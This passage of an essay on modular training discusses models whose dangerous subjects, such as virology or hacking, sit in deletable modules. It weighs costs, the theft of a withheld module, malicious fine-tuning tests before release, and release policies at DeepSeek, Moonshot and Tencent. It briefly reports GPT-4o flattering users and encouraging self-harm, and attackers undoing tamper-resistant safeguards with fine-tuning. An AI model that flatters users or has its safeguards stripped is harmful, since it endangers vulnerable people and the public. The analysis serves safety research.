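If every version needs its own later training, modules save less. Let pretraining cost 1, let later training cost r for each version, and let k be the number of versions:

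separate filtered models = k · (1 + r)

modules, with later training for each version = 1 + k · r

modules, with later training shared = 1 + r

With six versions and an invented value of 0.5 for r, these come to 9, 4 and 1.5. Most of the possible saving depends on whether the developer can train the complete model once and then delete modules from it.

Nobody has shown that GRAM works with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own answers. If the virology module is on while the model writes them, some answers will contain virology, and the core will train on them unless the developer labels them correctly. Switching the module off during this stage protects the core, but the module may then work poorly with the changed core. REX went through instruction tuning with its experts attached, but not reinforcement learning. Its public version still recovered some biology knowledge.

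### Choosing the subjects in advance

Like filtering, modular training requires the developer to choose the subjects before pretraining. If the developer chooses only virology and the finished model is alarmingly good at hacking, removing the virology module won't help. The developer would have to fall back on unlearning or a method like REX, or keep the weights private.

Labelling data is hard even when developers choose the subject in time. Text on the internet is in hundreds of languages, and whether a passage is harmful often depends on context. Casper and colleagues describe these as problems with filtering, but modular training has them too, since both methods start from a classifier. They also complain that developers rarely publish how much data they filtered or how much compute it took, so others can learn little from their attempts.

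GRAM and SGTM would also need some redesign. Their experiments used ordinary MLP layers, but many large open-weight models are mixtures of experts, whose routers and load-balancing losses could interfere with the modules. The redesign is routine engineering, but a mistake might show up only after an expensive training run.

### Guarding the withheld module

Publishing the core also makes the module easier to steal. A GRAM module has a tenth as many neurons as the core's MLP and no attention layers, so it is well under a tenth of the core's size. A thief who copies it can attach it to the public core to get the complete model, whereas stealing a trusted version that the developer trained separately would require copying every weight.

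An adapter for a public base model has the same weakness, since anyone who steals it can attach it to the base. Keeping the module on the developer's own servers reduces the risk of theft, but a laboratory that needs to run the model privately then can't use the module. The developer could also continue training the public core after deleting the module from it, so that a stolen copy no longer works well with the core. It is unknown how much training this would take, and a thief could presumably get the module working again with a little fine-tuning.

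A developer cannot take back a stolen module or fix a flaw in copies of the core that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o, a closed model, flatter users and encourage self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests that a developer can still slow the spread of a bad model by halting downloads, and make it obsolete sooner by publishing a safer replacement. Both measures are worth taking, but neither prevents people who already have the dangerous version from keeping it.

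### Testing the worst case before release

Since the developer gets only one chance, it needs to know before release what an attacker could make of the model. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag exercises.

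The resulting models did worse than o3, which was itself below OpenAI's "High" capability level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased the capability available in biology, but it did not advance the frontier much. The researchers say these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, and they offer the procedure as guidance for later releases.

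This is a much harder test than any used on a modular model so far. It includes practice on tasks, which the attacks on SGTM, GRAM and REX left out. The model can also look up missing information with the browser, so the test covers knowledge supplied at run time. A developer could apply the same procedure to a core after deleting its modules, and I think that should be the minimum before anyone publishes a core.

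OpenAI would have had to run the test on a filtered model too. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective, although other teams had succeeded in using filtering for biology.

The small experiments compared a core with a filtered model of the same size. That useful comparison is missing at full scale, because a developer that has paid to train the filtered model no longer needs the modular one. The developer could instead train matched pairs of modular and filtered models at smaller sizes and extrapolate. It could also compare the attacked core with models that are already public, as OpenAI did. That would answer a different question, which is whether the release would give attackers something new.

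Thinking Machines took a similar approach with Inkling and Inkling-Small, the open-weight models it released in 2026. It ran its own evaluations and a fine-tuning study of worst-case capabilities, and gave four outside organisations early access. Two of them were FAR.AI, which tested for dangerous knowledge and hacking skill, and Apollo Research, which tested for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

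If a release is judged against models that are already available, the value of a removable module depends on what others have published. If a stronger open model already contains the same virology, an attacker will use that one, and deleting the subject from a weaker model protects nobody. Removal is most useful to the developer with the most capable open model in a field. But if every developer compares its release with the best model available, each release can make the next one easier to justify.

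### What developers and institutes recommend

The UK AI Security Institute considers training-data curation and audits with full access to the weights especially important for open-weight models. It calls worst-case evaluation after adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step before release. It is critical of the tamper-resistant fine-tuning methods available in 2025, which attackers could undo in minutes with a few dozen examples. These views support the aim of modular training, but the institute recommends filtering training data.

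Thinking Machines wrote in July 2026 that it wants to know whether changes to the training data or later training can reduce dangerous capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge. It calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution". In the meantime, it proposes releasing models in stages, for instance first through a monitored service and then through hosted fine-tuning, and widening access as evidence accumulates. Hosted fine-tuning would suit a modular core because outsiders could try to teach it the missing subject while the developer watched and could still stop them.

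That month's argument over open weights began with Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that came close to the best American ones. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict such models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic didn't sign, but in a company post Amodei denied wanting a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The remark about modular training was an aside to his proposal for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

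Amodei agrees with much of the letter but not with its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei fears that in biology, a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence takes years. If so, withholding knowledge of virology is very valuable. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' weights, so if it ever adopted GRAM, it would be to control access on its own servers.

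### DeepSeek's conditions

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, one of the main Chinese developers of open-weight models, published a policy on when it would withhold weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which the company assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

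| Tier | The model's capability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the frontier | Further analysis, mitigation and approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier reference model | Documented evidence of a sufficient margin below the company's red lines |

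DeepSeek must test candidates for open release without the safeguards that protect its hosted service. This requirement is sensible, but it is weaker than OpenAI's procedure if testers only switch the safeguards off and don't retrain the model. Hosting a model and publishing its weights also require separate approvals, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains, so the company could host a model while keeping its weights private.

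A modular model would fit these rules well. DeepSeek could host the complete version and submit only the core for open release. If the model reached L3 in biology alone, deleting the biology module might lower its tier. The policy already allows something similar. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can postpone the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix.

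The policy's status is uncertain. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, a day after it was posted.

### Models released with less hacking knowledge

Two Chinese companies have tried to publish models with less knowledge of attacks, both by leaving out training data. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and reinforcement-learning environments of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said in October that it would publish the weights by 4 November and that it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

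K3.1 Pro started from the finished Kimi K3, so leaving data out of its later training can't remove anything K3 learned in pretraining. At most, it prevents K3.1 Pro from becoming much better at hacking than K3, which is close to Moonshot's stated goal.

On 4 November Tencent released Hy4, whose cybersecurity training it had limited to "defensive" content, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters' reporting, adds that Tencent left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and probing them for weak points, but trained the model to find flaws in software and help fix them. The company's specialists found no sign of increased risk. Tencent promised to publish the weights later, together with a report on its safety tests.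 That report should show whether anyone tried to teach the model the missing skills.

A model that can find flaws can do part of an attacker's work, even if its training was only "defensive". The other part, building exploits, may be easier to withhold. Kimi K3 was much better at general programming than at exploits. A US official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from one of Anthropic's Claude models, and The Decoder suggests this could explain the gap. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced attack requests, so those answers would have contained little about exploits. If so, K3 is an accidental example of data selection that limited exploit-building while preserving coding ability. But the accusation is disputed between rival companies and governments, and other differences in training could explain the gap.

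No developer appears to have released a general-purpose model after training a dangerous subject into a module and then deleting the module. The closest example is the small research model with a key-locked tier, which holds nothing dangerous. Moonshot and Tencent had little reason to use this method, because each wanted one public model that knew less about attacks, and leaving out data is a simpler way to get that.
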